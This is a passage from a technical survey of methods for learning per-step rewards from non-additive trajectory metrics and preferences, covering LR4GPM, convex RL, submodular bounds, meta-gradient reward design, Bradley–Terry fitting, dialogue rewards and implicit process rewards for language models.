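Refitting doesn't help in game B if the agent starts with both probabilities of action 1 above 0.53. The fitted reward is then higher for action 1 at both steps, so each update makes action 1 more likely. The agent converges to the suboptimal (1,1), which scores 0.9. Occasional exploration doesn't change this, because switching only one action gives a score of 0.

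Learning stops at (1,1) because it is a true local maximum for a policy without memory. The surrogate's gradient is exact here, and REINFORCE with the metric itself would stop there too. If the state records the first action, the agent can get past this point, provided it still explores. It can then learn to follow a 0 with another 0, which makes 0 the better first action.

### LR4GPM

Qian and colleagues build refitting into a complete algorithm called LR4GPM, short for "learning rewards for global performance metrics". It optimises metrics of the form ρ(E[ν(τ)]). The reward network produces a vector of several numbers at each step, and G_θ(τ) is the vector of their sums. A polynomial ρ̂ with learned coefficients then combines the averages of these sums into one number. For n batches of trajectories, B_1 to B_n, the loss is

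(1/n) Σ_k [ρ(mean of ν(τ) over B_k) − ρ̂(mean of G_θ(τ) over B_k)]².

Qian and colleagues learn ρ̂ instead of using the known ρ so that it can compensate for errors in the reward network.

Training alternates between the reward and the policy:

1. Draw batches of stored trajectories and update r_θ and ρ̂ to reduce the loss.
2. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps with r_θ and ρ̂ frozen.
3. Make several candidate policies from the last update, score each on the true metric with new trajectories, and keep the best.
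4. Store trajectories from that policy and return to the first step.

The fit and the policy training both stop before completion. The fit only has to be good enough to improve the policy, and the improved policy supplies better data for the next fit. The policy learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. This suits the fitted reward, which is accurate only near the current policy.

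LR4GPM estimates an action's advantage by applying ρ̂ to the later rewards and subtracting ρ̂ of the critic's estimate for the state. The published formula averages the later rewards over the whole batch, so, taken literally, it gives an action only a small share of the credit for its own consequences. By the chain rule from the first section, a more direct weight would be each trajectory's summed vector multiplied by the slopes of ρ̂ at the current averages.

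The method also needs several additions to make training stable. The policy's rewards come from a mixture of the current network and an older copy, the *target reward network*, so they don't change abruptly after a refit. The reward network has the highest learning rate, followed by the critic and then the policy. An extra term in the loss pushes the components of the reward vector apart. In *optimistic sampling*, the algorithm draws more batches than it uses and fits the reward only to those with the highest metric. In the driving test below, it draws 84 batches of 20 trajectories each and keeps 64 of the batches.

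Optimistic sampling makes the reward more accurate around good trajectories, but it breaks the on-policy condition, as does using stored trajectories from older policies. The agent also discounts its rewards. The exact-gradient result therefore doesn't apply to LR4GPM, and the evidence for LR4GPM comes from experiments in three domains. For every method, Qian and colleagues chose the settings using five runs per configuration, then reran the best configuration 20 times.

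The simplest test used four MuJoCo robots. The metric was the discounted sum of the usual rewards, and LR4GPM had no access to the individual rewards. LR4GPM nearly matched PPO trained on the true per-step rewards on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with the largest gap on Walker2D. It beat PPO on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target. Qian and colleagues attribute the Reacher result to sparse reward. That explanation is doubtful, because their appendix defines the reward as a penalty for the distance to the target plus a control cost, which would normally give feedback at every step.

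In the data-centre test, where the metric was log(throughput) − log(delay), the main competitor was PPO with a hand-designed reward for high bandwidth use, short queues and even allocation. LR4GPM learned slightly more slowly but ended with a higher score. A variant that learned separate rewards for throughput and delay did only as well as the hand-designed reward.

The driving test used the metric from a 2020 competition. On the loop-shaped road in the test, the metric was

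0.4·A·(1 − B/B_max) + 0.1·(1 − C/W) + 0.5·D/L.

A is the share of routes completed without a serious infraction such as a crash. B is the average time taken, and B_max is the maximum time. C is the average distance from the centre of the lane, and W is half the road's width. D is the average distance driven along the route, and L is the route's length. The metric is nonlinear because it multiplies two averages, A and B. LR4GPM outperformed PPO trained on the reward functions of the competition's winner and runner-up. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the competitors had put a lot of work into those rewards.

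LR4GPM also did better than PPO with a single learned scalar reward, whose expected discounted sum had to predict the metric directly. Qian and colleagues see this as evidence that a scalar reward is not sufficient for such metrics. This is true of a fixed reward, as the section on exact rewriting showed, but a scalar reward refitted at every policy can still give the exact gradient of a smooth ρ. The scalar version may therefore have done worse because its reward went out of date sooner between refits. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the vector from that of ρ̂, since the scalar version had neither.

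Removing any one of four additions (the target network, the diversity term, optimistic sampling and the choice among candidate policies) lowered the driving score. Without optimistic sampling, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Choosing among candidate policies made little difference early on and more later. These tests cover one simulator, so the additions may matter less elsewhere.

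LR4GPM assumes a known formula for the metric, with a differentiable ρ. The measurements ν can be anything computable from a trajectory, including whether it succeeded. The method also needs many scores, since each round of the driving test evaluates 16 candidate policies on new trajectories. This is practical in a simulator but would be expensive if every score required a laboratory test or a human judge.

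### Using the metric's slope as the reward

For some metrics, calculus gives the local surrogate without any regression. Let d(s,a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and suppose the metric is a function F(d) of these frequencies. When the policy changes slightly, the metric changes by the sum of each frequency's change times the slope of F in that frequency. So the reward

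r(s,a) = ∂F/∂d(s,a),

evaluated at the current frequencies, gives the exact policy gradient. In ordinary reinforcement learning F is linear, and its slopes are the usual fixed rewards. Researchers call the problem convex reinforcement learning if the objective is a convex cost to minimise, and reinforcement learning with general utilities if F can have any shape.

A common example is exploration, where F is the entropy of the visits, −Σ d·ln d, and the reward is −ln d − 1. An agent that spends 90% of its time in one room and 10% in another gets a reward of −0.89 in the first and 1.30 in the second. The gap between the rewards narrows as the agent spends more time in the second room, and disappears when its time is split evenly. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) recomputes such rewards for each new policy. This adds little work, because the same trajectories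 provide both the rewards and the action-value estimates.

If the agent instead maximises each reward fully before recomputing it, it spends all its time in the second room, then all its time in the first, and so on. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that no fixed reward can solve every problem of this kind. Any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas maximising entropy can require randomness.

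They solve this by computing the slopes at the average frequencies of all policies so far. In the two rooms, the first room's share of this average goes from 90% to 45%, 63% and 48% in successive rounds and approaches 50%. With suitable learning algorithms, the gap to the optimum after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K.

However, every policy after the first stays in a single room. Only the average over policies is balanced, so an agent that picks one of these policies for each episode would still explore only one room per episode. This is the difference, described in the first section, between scoring an average and averaging scores. If the metric scores single episodes, its expected value is generally not a function of the average frequencies, and this approach doesn't apply.

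### Additive lower bounds

In *Global Reinforcement Learning*, De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024) construct local surrogates for scores of single trajectories, treating each trajectory as a set of state-time pairs. A score is *submodular* if a pair adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. For example, a drone gains less from photographing a field it has already covered. A score is *supermodular* if a pair adds more to a larger set, as when several steps are useful only together.

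For a submodular score, the method lists the pairs in the current trajectory first and all other pairs after them. The reward for each pair is the amount it adds to the score of the pairs before it. Suppose the drone's current route is stop A, which covers fields 1 to 3, then stop B, which covers fields 3 and 4. The rewards are 3 for A and 1 for B, which add up to the true score of 4. If stop C, which covers fields 4 to 6, comes next in the list, its reward is 2 because only fields 5 and 6 are new.

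These rewards telescope, so they sum to the true score of the current trajectory. Because the metric is submodular, their sum over any other trajectory is at most that trajectory's true score. For example, the sum for A then C is 5, while the true score is 6. If the environment is deterministic and the agent finds the trajectory with the highest sum, the true score can't fall, because the new trajectory's true score is at least its sum, which is at least the old trajectory's true score. A least-squares fit has no such guarantee away from the current policy.

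A similar bound exists for supermodular scores, but it can be useless. Suppose success requires all ten steps and the current trajectory fails at two of them. Adding any single step to an empty set, or removing one from the current trajectory, leaves the score unchanged, so every reward derived from the bound is zero. The least-squares reward is small here but has the right sign.

De Santi and colleagues measure how far a score is from additive by its *curvature* k, which is 0 for a sum and at most 1. For a submodular score that never falls when pairs are added, one round of the method loses at most a fraction k of the best achievable score, so with a curvature of 0.3 the first round gets at least 70% of the best score. For supermodular scores, the loss is at most a fraction (2k − k²)/(1 − k) of the best score. This fraction exceeds 1 once k passes 0.38, and the bound then guarantees nothing.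 The all-steps-succeed metric has a curvature of 1, so it gets no guarantee. Much of this difficulty is unavoidable. De Santi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, for every value of the supermodular curvature k there are problems where no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − k of the best score.

The experiments ran the method on a grid with 400 states, with tasks such as choosing where to take measurements and covering an area while avoiding unsafe cells. The method did clearly better than an agent that received each state's score in isolation and added up the scores. On the measurement task, it came close to the best policy with full memory. These experiments assume known transitions and a known scoring function. When transitions are random, the method averages the bounds over trajectories from the current policy, and the score can fall from one round to the next.

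### Choosing a reward by its results

All the methods so far choose a reward because it approximates the metric, at least locally. The alternative is to choose whatever reward leads the agent to the best policy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, call this the *optimal reward problem*:

θ* = argmax_θ E[R(τ) | the agent learns or plans with r_θ].

(Their R is the designer's own long-run reward, but the definition works for any metric.)

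Game B shows that fitting the metric accurately and leading the agent to a high score are different goals. A reward of 0.5 for choosing 0 at either step gives (0,0) a total of 1 and (1,1) a total of 0. When the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 at each step, this reward has a mean squared error of 0.70, against 0.03 for the least-squares fit. Yet an agent that maximises this reward scores 1, while one that maximises the least-squares fit stays at 0.9.

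Sorg and colleagues focus mainly on agents with limitations, such as planning only a few steps ahead or relying on a wrong model of the environment. Such an agent may do better with a reward that differs from the designer's. In their main test environment, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. A bird that plans only a few moves ahead may not find a distant worm, so a bonus for visiting places it hasn't seen recently can help it, even though the designer cares only about worms eaten. Sorg and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough reward can fully compensate for an arbitrarily bad model. Because that reward corrects for the agent's mistakes as well as describing the task, it may not suit another agent.

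An optimal reward, chosen for the results of training on it, is harder to check than a fitted one. A fitted reward can be checked by comparing its sums over new trajectories with those trajectories' scores. An optimal reward need not predict any scores, so the only way to test it is to train an agent on it.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, apply the idea to agents that learn by policy gradient. Their method, LIRPG, asks how a small change in the reward would affect the true score after the next policy update. The update moves the policy's parameters from φ to φ′, so with J(φ′) as the expected true score afterwards, the chain rule gives

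∇_θ J(φ′) = ∇_φ′ J(φ′) · ∇_θ φ′.

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient at the new policy, and the second is the effect of the reward parameters on the update. Their product is a *meta-gradient*, a gradient taken through a step of learning. LIRPG avoids running a second episode for the new policy by reusing the first episode and reweighting its actions by their new probabilities.

LIRPG does not require an additive metric, because the policy gradient accepts any R(τ). However, the first factor is then as noisy and as local as REINFORCE. In game B, if an agent already prefers action 1 at both steps, the true gradient points towards choosing action 1 more often, so LIRPG would increase the reward for action 1 and lead to the same 0.9.

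Zheng and colleagues mostly added the learned reward to the true one. On each of 15 Atari games, agents with the added reward beat agents using the same algorithm with only the true reward, by more than 10% on nine of the games. The comparison somewhat favours LIRPG, because they report its results with the best settings for each game but left the baseline at its defaults.

Their MuJoCo test is closer to the problem of replacing a metric. They delivered the true reward only once every 20 steps and, in one version, trained the policy on the learned reward alone. That version did about as well as using both rewards on three of the five robots, better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper. A reward trained only for its effect on learning can therefore replace the original in these tasks, although the hidden metric was again a sum.

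*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) takes the meta-gradient through many policy updates and trains the reward on agents that start from different random policies. This could in principle solve game B, because rewarding action 0 at both steps leads every starting policy to a score of 1. But longer chains of updates make the meta-gradient harder to estimate. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares two estimators on small problems with a learned reward table. With one policy update, both correlate about equally well with the true meta-gradient. After five, the correlation is low for the estimator that uses plain automatic differentiation but still fairly high for the one designed to reduce bias.

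## Learning per-step rewards from rankings of trajectories

Least-squares fitting needs a number for every trajectory and assumes that the number's size is meaningful. Sometimes only the order is known. A person can often tell which of two robot runs is better without being able to score either, and an automatic metric may order runs sensibly even though a score of 80 isn't twice as good as a score of 40. In such cases, it makes sense to require only that the sums G_θ put trajectories in the same order as the metric.

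### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual loss comes from a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry, which explains the results of paired comparisons by hidden scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to deep reinforcement learning. The hidden score of a trajectory is its summed reward, and the probability that τ_1 beats τ_2 is

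P(τ_1 ≻ τ_2) = exp G_θ(τ_1) / (exp G_θ(τ_1) + exp G_θ(τ_2)) = σ(G_θ(τ_1) − G_θ(τ_2)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

Suppose the network gives the three steps of one trajectory rewards of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and those of another 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the first wins is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the first wins and 1.31 if it loses. If it loses, the gradient pushes every reward in the first trajectory down and every reward in the second up, all with the same strength (0.73). As with least squares, it takes many labels to identify which steps were responsible.

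Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and trained the reward and the policy at the same time. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the Atari and simulated robot tasks they tried. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the summed rewards of two clips differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss on a mistaken answer from 10 to 3.

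Comparisons do not determine the scale or zero point of the reward. If the summed rewards already order every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss further. Adding a constant to every step's reward has no effect when the trajectories have equal length, but it can strongly affect an agent that controls when the episode ends, since a positive constant rewards it for continuing. Christiano and colleagues rescale the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation.

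Short clips are a problem for non-additive metrics because a clip may have no score of its own. People also may not judge a clip by its summed reward. *SP3O* (2026) describes the objection by Knox and colleagues that a person may prefer a clip because of the state it ends in, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model that adds the value of the last state to the clip's summed reward. Comparing complete trajectories is safer when the metric scores only those.

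### What the order determines

Any increasing transformation of the metric leaves all comparisons unchanged, so the network can fit whichever transformation is closest to a sum of per-step rewards. For example, the final value of a $1 investment is the product of its yearly growth factors. One fund grows by factors of 1.8 and 0.5 and ends at $0.90, while another grows by 1.1 and 1.0 and ends at $1.10. Adding the factors ranks the first fund higher (2.3 against 2.1), but adding their logarithms gives −0.11 and 0.10, which is the right order. The logarithm turns any product of positive terms into a sum, so the reward r = log x, where x is the year's growth factor, orders every pair of trajectories correctly. Least squares could also learn this reward if someone took the logarithm of the scores first, but the ranking loss doesn't require knowing the right transformation.

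A worst-step score is also easier to match with per-step rewards when only the ranking has to agree. Suppose an episode has two steps, each graded from 0 to 3, and a grade of x earns a reward of −10^(−x). Grades of 0 and 3 then total −1.001 and grades of 1 and 1 total −0.2, so the episode with the better worst step ranks higher. This works for longer episodes as long as the base, here 10, exceeds the number of steps. The sum can break ties in the metric, but it never reverses a strict ranking.

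Some metrics remain non-additive under every transformation. In game A from the previous section, (0,0) beats (1,0) by 1 to 0.6, but (0,1) loses to (1,1) by 0 to 0.6. In a sum, changing the first action has the same effect whatever the second action is, so no sum can get both comparisons right. With one comparison for each pair of trajectories, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the two first actions equal rewards. That is slightly better than least squares, which gives the wrong one a higher reward, but the agent still has no reason to choose (0,0) over (1,0).

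### What the order leaves open

When outcomes are random, a ranking of single trajectories doesn't determine how policies rank by average score. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two lotteries. The safe one always pays 0, and the risky one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The risky lottery beats the safe one in 90% of comparisons. If the reward network's only input is the choice of lottery, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the risky one a reward log 9 (about 2.2) higher.

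Including the outcomes in the network's input doesn't necessarily help. The network then learns that 1 is better than 0 and 0 is better than −20, but rewards of 1, 0 and −1 also fit that order. With these rewards, the risky lottery is worth 0.8 on average. More generally, an agent takes the gamble whenever the learned loss is less than nine times the learned gain. The true ratio is 20, but the order of the three outcomes doesn't determine it.

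The logarithm can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an investment triples in value or falls to a fifth, with equal probability. Its average growth factor is 1.6, but the average logarithm is −0.26, so an agent trained on r = log x would keep cash. If the metric is the expected final value, this reward leads to the wrong policy even though it ranks all trajectories correctly.

Mistakes in the labels can help show how far apart returns are. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons determine only the order of returns, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also determine the differences between them, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In practice this works only for small differences, because under that model a judge would prefer a return of −20 to a return of 0 only about once in 485 million comparisons. Rankings computed from an automatic metric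 contain no such mistakes, so they lose the sizes of the differences between its scores.

Another option is to collect different comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) considers preferences between distributions of trajectories as well as between single trajectories. In its example, ranking success, idling and a crash doesn't show whether a mixture of successes and crashes is better than idling, but comparing the mixture with idling does. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that, under two axioms, a person's choices between unfinished trajectories determine their preferences between lotteries.

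Refitting the reward on new data doesn't solve the problem either. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the label minus the predicted probability replaces the least-squares error in the previous section's exact-gradient argument. An agent that uses σ(G_θ(τ_1) − G_θ(τ_2)) instead of the sums therefore follows an exact gradient, but of the *win rate*, the probability that a trajectory beats another from the current policy.

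Win rates may not even produce a consistent ranking. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) constructs three policies:

| Policy | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (20%) or 0.01 (80%) | 0.208 |
| B | 0.02 always | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.3 |

Policy B beats policy A 80% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 52% of the time. No single number per policy can reproduce this cycle. B also usually beats A even though B's average is about a tenth of A's.

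None of this matters when the environment and the policy are deterministic, because each policy then produces one trajectory and the best trajectory belongs to the best policy. Numerical scores don't always avoid the problem, though. Yu ran GRPO on the two lotteries, and it chose the risky one in all 20 runs. GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which shrinks the effect of a rare disaster.

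When the trajectory metric is an ordinary sum of per-step rewards, learning from comparisons instead of scores requires little extra data. Ren and Xie prove that the required number of trajectories grows with episode length at the same rate for both kinds of feedback, up to constants that depend on the preference model.

### Dialogue rewards learned from automatic scores

Most rankings in this literature come from people or from a hidden sum of rewards. Task-oriented dialogue is an exception, because the ranking came from an automatic metric that isn't a sum. MultiWOZ 2.0 is a collection of 10,438 conversations in which a tourist asks a clerk about hotels, trains, restaurants and so on. The standard combined score is

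(Inform + Success)/2 + BLEU.

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable place or service, Success is the percentage in which it answers every request, and BLEU measures how closely its wording matches the human clerk's. Success is all-or-nothing within a dialogue, much like the all-steps-succeed metric.

*Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2021) learns a reward for each turn from nearly the same score. The method, CASPI, trains ten simple dialogue models and records their answers after every pass through the data, which produces dialogues of widely varying quality. A network then gives each turn a reward between 0 and 1. For two dialogues with scores M_1 and M_2, the label is M_1/(M_1 + M_2) instead of a plain win or loss. The prediction is G_θ(τ_1)/(G_θ(τ_1) + G_θ(τ_2)). This ratio worked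 better than the version with exponentials.

This loss is closer to return decomposition than to a ranking loss. It is lowest when the sums have the same ratio as the scores, so a perfect fit reproduces the metric up to a constant factor. If the loss used exponentials of the sums, the same labels would make the sums differ by log(M_1/M_2), and the network would fit the logarithm of the metric. In both cases, the labels contain more information than the order of the trajectories, and transforming the metric would change the result.

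The learned rewards look sensible. In one conversation about a train, the turn that makes the booking gets 0.23, the turn that offers a train gets 0.13, and the goodbye gets 0.02. CASPI uses the rewards as weights when it trains a dialogue model to imitate the human clerks, so the model learns more from turns with higher rewards.

Ramachandran and colleagues noticed that all-or-nothing success makes the reward for one turn depend on later turns, so they also tried the fraction of requests answered, which is closer to a sum. With all the training data, the combined score was 108.1 using the fraction and 106.8 using all-or-nothing success. All-or-nothing success did better with 10% or 20% of the data, so the more additive metric had no consistent advantage.

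*Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang et al., 2023) extends the approach to more than two dialogues at a time. Its RewardNet loss compares each dialogue's share of the total score with its share of the total predicted reward, and CASPI's loss is the special case with two dialogues. Its RewardMLE loss uses only the dialogues' ranking by score. It multiplies the probability that the best dialogue comes first, the probability that the second-best comes first among the rest, and so on. If three dialogues have summed predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are shares of the exponentials of these sums, the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

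| Method | What it learns from | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| MinTL, no learned reward | – | 97.8 |
| CASPI, rerun | Score shares of 2 dialogues | 104.8 |
| RewardNet | Score shares of 3 dialogues | 106.3 |
| RewardMLE | Order of 5 dialogues | 106.4 |

The three learned-reward results are averages over five runs, whereas CASPI's original figure of 108.1 was a median. Ignoring the sizes of the scores does not seem to have hurt performance here, although the two new losses also differ in the number of dialogues they use and in how they turn sums into probabilities.

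These experiments barely test how the reward holds up under optimisation, since all three methods in the table only reweight human replies. Feng and colleagues also tried optimising the reward directly, which added less than one point. They set the discount factor to 0 for this, so each turn was trained only on its own reward and got no credit for helping later turns. This is risky because the fitted reward might fall entirely on the booking, with none for the question that made it possible.

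However, when trained on little data, CASPI's agents sometimes booked a taxi before asking for the destination, or gave long answers full of unnecessary information. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute both problems to gaps in the automatic metric. When they added human judgements of 40 dialogues to the reward training, three human raters found the replies more appropriate and more fluent.

### Replacing the sum

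If no sum can produce the right order, the model can combine the per-step rewards in another way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, learn a reward for each token and compare four ways of combining them: the sum, the average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. The soft maximum is proportional to

β log Σ_t exp(r_t/β),

and the soft minimum replaces β with −β. They were worried that a sum of positive rewards favours longer texts. On a news summarisation task, the average did best with a ROUGE-L score (another measure of word overlap) of 38.2, followed by the soft minimum with 38.0, the sum with 37.9 and the soft maximum with 37.3.

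The soft maximum and soft minimum can't produce any ordering of texts that a sum of different rewards could not. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the soft maximum orders texts exactly as the sum of exp(r_t/β) does, and similar reasoning applies to the soft minimum. Neither removes the length bias. With β = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, as in these experiments, each token adds between 1 and 1.65 to the sum inside the soft maximum, so twenty tokens with the lowest reward beat twelve with the highest. The soft minimum favors shorter texts instead. Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords don't make a good summary, but length may be part of the reason.

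Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, go further by replacing the sum with Σ_t w_t·r̂_t. The reward r̂_t depends on everything up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip, so a critical moment can dominate the judgement. They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves, and trained agents on recorded data with each learned reward:

| Tasks | True reward | Markovian sum | LSTM sum | Preference Transformer |
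|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Running and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The large lead in the mazes may not come from modelling non-additive preferences, because the method also performed well when a program labelled the clips by an ordinary sum of rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history produces a reward that is easier to learn from.

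The agent's training also doesn't match the preference model, because the agent receives r̂_t without the weights. Suppose one clip has rewards of 10 and 0 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and another has rewards of 2 and 2 with equal weights. The preference model scores them 1 and 2, but their plain sums are 10 and 4, so the agent would favour the clip that the model ranks lower. Yang and colleagues' prompt-writing task has a similar mismatch, because the language model maximises the average token reward whichever aggregate was used to fit the rewards.

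*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by keeping the sum of per-step rewards and adding a memory. This is state augmentation again, but an LSTM learns what to remember, and both the reward function and the policy receive its hidden state. Multiple instance learning means labelling individual items when only whole groups have labels; here the items are steps and the groups are trajectories. The trajectory labels are numerical scores, not rankings, but the same network could be trained on comparisons.

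In one of the five tasks, a treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key, but the state records only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted the total score with a mean squared error of 7.8, against 0.4 to 0.5 for the three networks with memory. One of those three predicted only totals and used the differences between successive predictions as per-step rewards, much as RUDDER does. Its totals were the most accurate, but its per-step rewards were hardly better than those of the network without memory. Agents trained with the better of the other two networks came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on two tasks.

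*RLAF* (2025) generates trajectory comparisons with a finite automaton instead of human labels, so that an agent can learn tasks in which events must happen in a required order. *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several transformer-based preference models, because people who label the same clips may apply different criteria. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses comparisons based on an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory, and lets the policy depend on the whole history.

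Yu drops the reward model. The method runs several trajectories from the same starting state, compares what happens from a given time onwards, and credits each action with its trajectory's wins minus losses. In tests on six environments, a reward model trained on the same comparisons never did better than this method, and it did worse when per-step rewards explained the comparisons poorly. However, the method needs new comparisons for every policy update, and it still optimizes the win rate instead of the average score.

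## Per-step rewards from outcome labels in language models

Language models are often trained on a single score for a whole answer, which may contain thousands of tokens. A program computes the score by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. An agent that shops on a website or tidies a simulated house can take dozens of actions before it receives a score for success or failure. This is the return-decomposition problem again, with longer trajectories and much larger networks.

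The problem is easier for language models in one respect, because the state is the whole text so far and already contains the memory that earlier examples had to add. Only one path leads to each state, as in Skalse and Abate's tree-shaped environments, so any score for a finished text is an exact sum of per-step rewards and the interaction residual is zero. With a pass/fail label, RUDDER's reward for each step is the change in the probability of success.

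The difficulty is estimating the probabilities. A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer, and training one normally requires a label for every step. People can write these labels, or the language model can generate them by completing the answer many times from each step and counting the successes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that the second method needs 80 generations per question, for ten steps with eight completions each. Each new policy also needs new labels.

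### Rewards from a probability ratio

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels by using a reward that is a sum by construction. They take two copies of a language model, train one (π_θ) and freeze the other (π_ref). The reward for an answer y is

G_θ(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β sets the scale. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

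r_θ(y_t) = β log [π_θ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)],

where y_<t is the text before token t, including the question. This is the *implicit reward*. With β = 0.05, a token that the trained copy considers twice as likely as the frozen copy does has a reward of 0.035.

The labels are verdicts on whole answers, with l = 1 for a correct answer and l = 0 for a wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is

−l · log σ(G_θ) − (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(G_θ)).

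The prediction σ(G_θ) is a nonlinear function of the sum, so the sum estimates the log-odds of success. Yuan and colleagues also train on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section applied to these implicit rewards.

The probabilities under π_θ must add up to one, which limits the totals. Suppose the frozen model solves a problem half the time and all correct answers have the same total. That total can be at most β log 2, or 0.035, which the sigmoid turns into a 51% chance of success. The network can fit its training sample much better than this, because the sampled answers are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Wrong answers can have very negative totals, so the reward may rank answers well even if it forecasts success poorly.

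Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the first t token rewards equals

β log E[exp(G_θ(y)/β) | first t tokens],

where the average is over the frozen model's ways of completing the answer. They describe this as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. However, it is an exponential average, which gives most of its weight to the best completions when β is small. If 1% of completions have a total of 1 and the rest have 0, the ordinary average is 0.01, but this one is 0.77. The equation also holds for any two language models, trained or not, and G_θ is the model's own total rather than the true verdict. It therefore shows that the partial sums are consistent with the totals, but not that either is accurate.

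The method did well at choosing among finished answers. Yuan and colleagues used it to train a model on about 33,000 maths questions with eight answers each. The model then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 new answers, scoring each by its lowest step reward. The average accuracy over three answer-generating models was 50.4% with DPO and 48.4% with cross-entropy, compared with 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by counting successful completions. Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Part of this ability was there before training, since the untrained model's probabilities alone gave 45.8%.

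### Updating the reward during training

Because the implicit reward needs only verdicts, which the trainer collects anyway, it can keep learning as the policy changes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use this in a method called PRIME. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a program scores them.
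2. The method drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The reward model π_θ learns from the remaining answers and their scores.
4. Each token gets an advantage made of two parts. One is the answer's score minus the average score of the other three answers. The other is the sum of the implicit rewards from that token onwards, after subtracting a baseline from each.
5. The policy takes a PPO step.

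The reward model starts as a copy of the initial policy, so it needs no training stage of its own. Cui and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from a reward model trained separately on additional answers.

PRIME does not preserve the totals, because it adds G_θ to the outcome instead of dividing up the outcome. On the other hand, it is not very sensitive to how G_θ is spread over the tokens. As the first section explained, weighting an action by the rewards that follow it gives the same expected gradient as weighting it by the total. Without discounting, moving reward from one token to another therefore changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected direction. (The baseline does add a term that depends on the answer's length.)

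The sigmoid can affect how policies are ranked when scores are graded. For code, PRIME's label is the fraction of tests passed. If the fit were perfect, programs that pass 10%, 60% and 99% of their tests would have totals of −2.2, 0.4 and 4.6. A policy that alternates between the 10% and 99% programs would average 1.2, so G_θ would rank it above a policy that always passes 60%, even though it passes only 54.5% on average. Adding the true score to G_θ doesn't reverse this ranking.

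### When only the total is trained

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that implicit rewards have a basic mismatch between training and use. The loss constrains only the total reward for a complete answer, but the trainer uses the rewards of individual tokens and steps. Suppose a correct ten-step solution has a total reward of 1. The loss is the same whether each step gets 0.1 or the formatting of the final answer gets all of it. If correct answers in the data tend to have tidier formatting, the network may learn to reward the formatting, much as a reward network could learn to reward the "done" button in an earlier example.

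In principle, the totals of all possible answers would determine every probability under π_θ, and therefore every token reward. But training covers only a handful of answers per question, so the individual rewards depend largely on how the network generalises.

Their remedy, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), trains a success score for every *prefix*, meaning the answer up to some token. The score after t tokens is the average log-ratio so far:

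v_t = (β/t) · Σ_{i≤t} log [π_θ(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i)].

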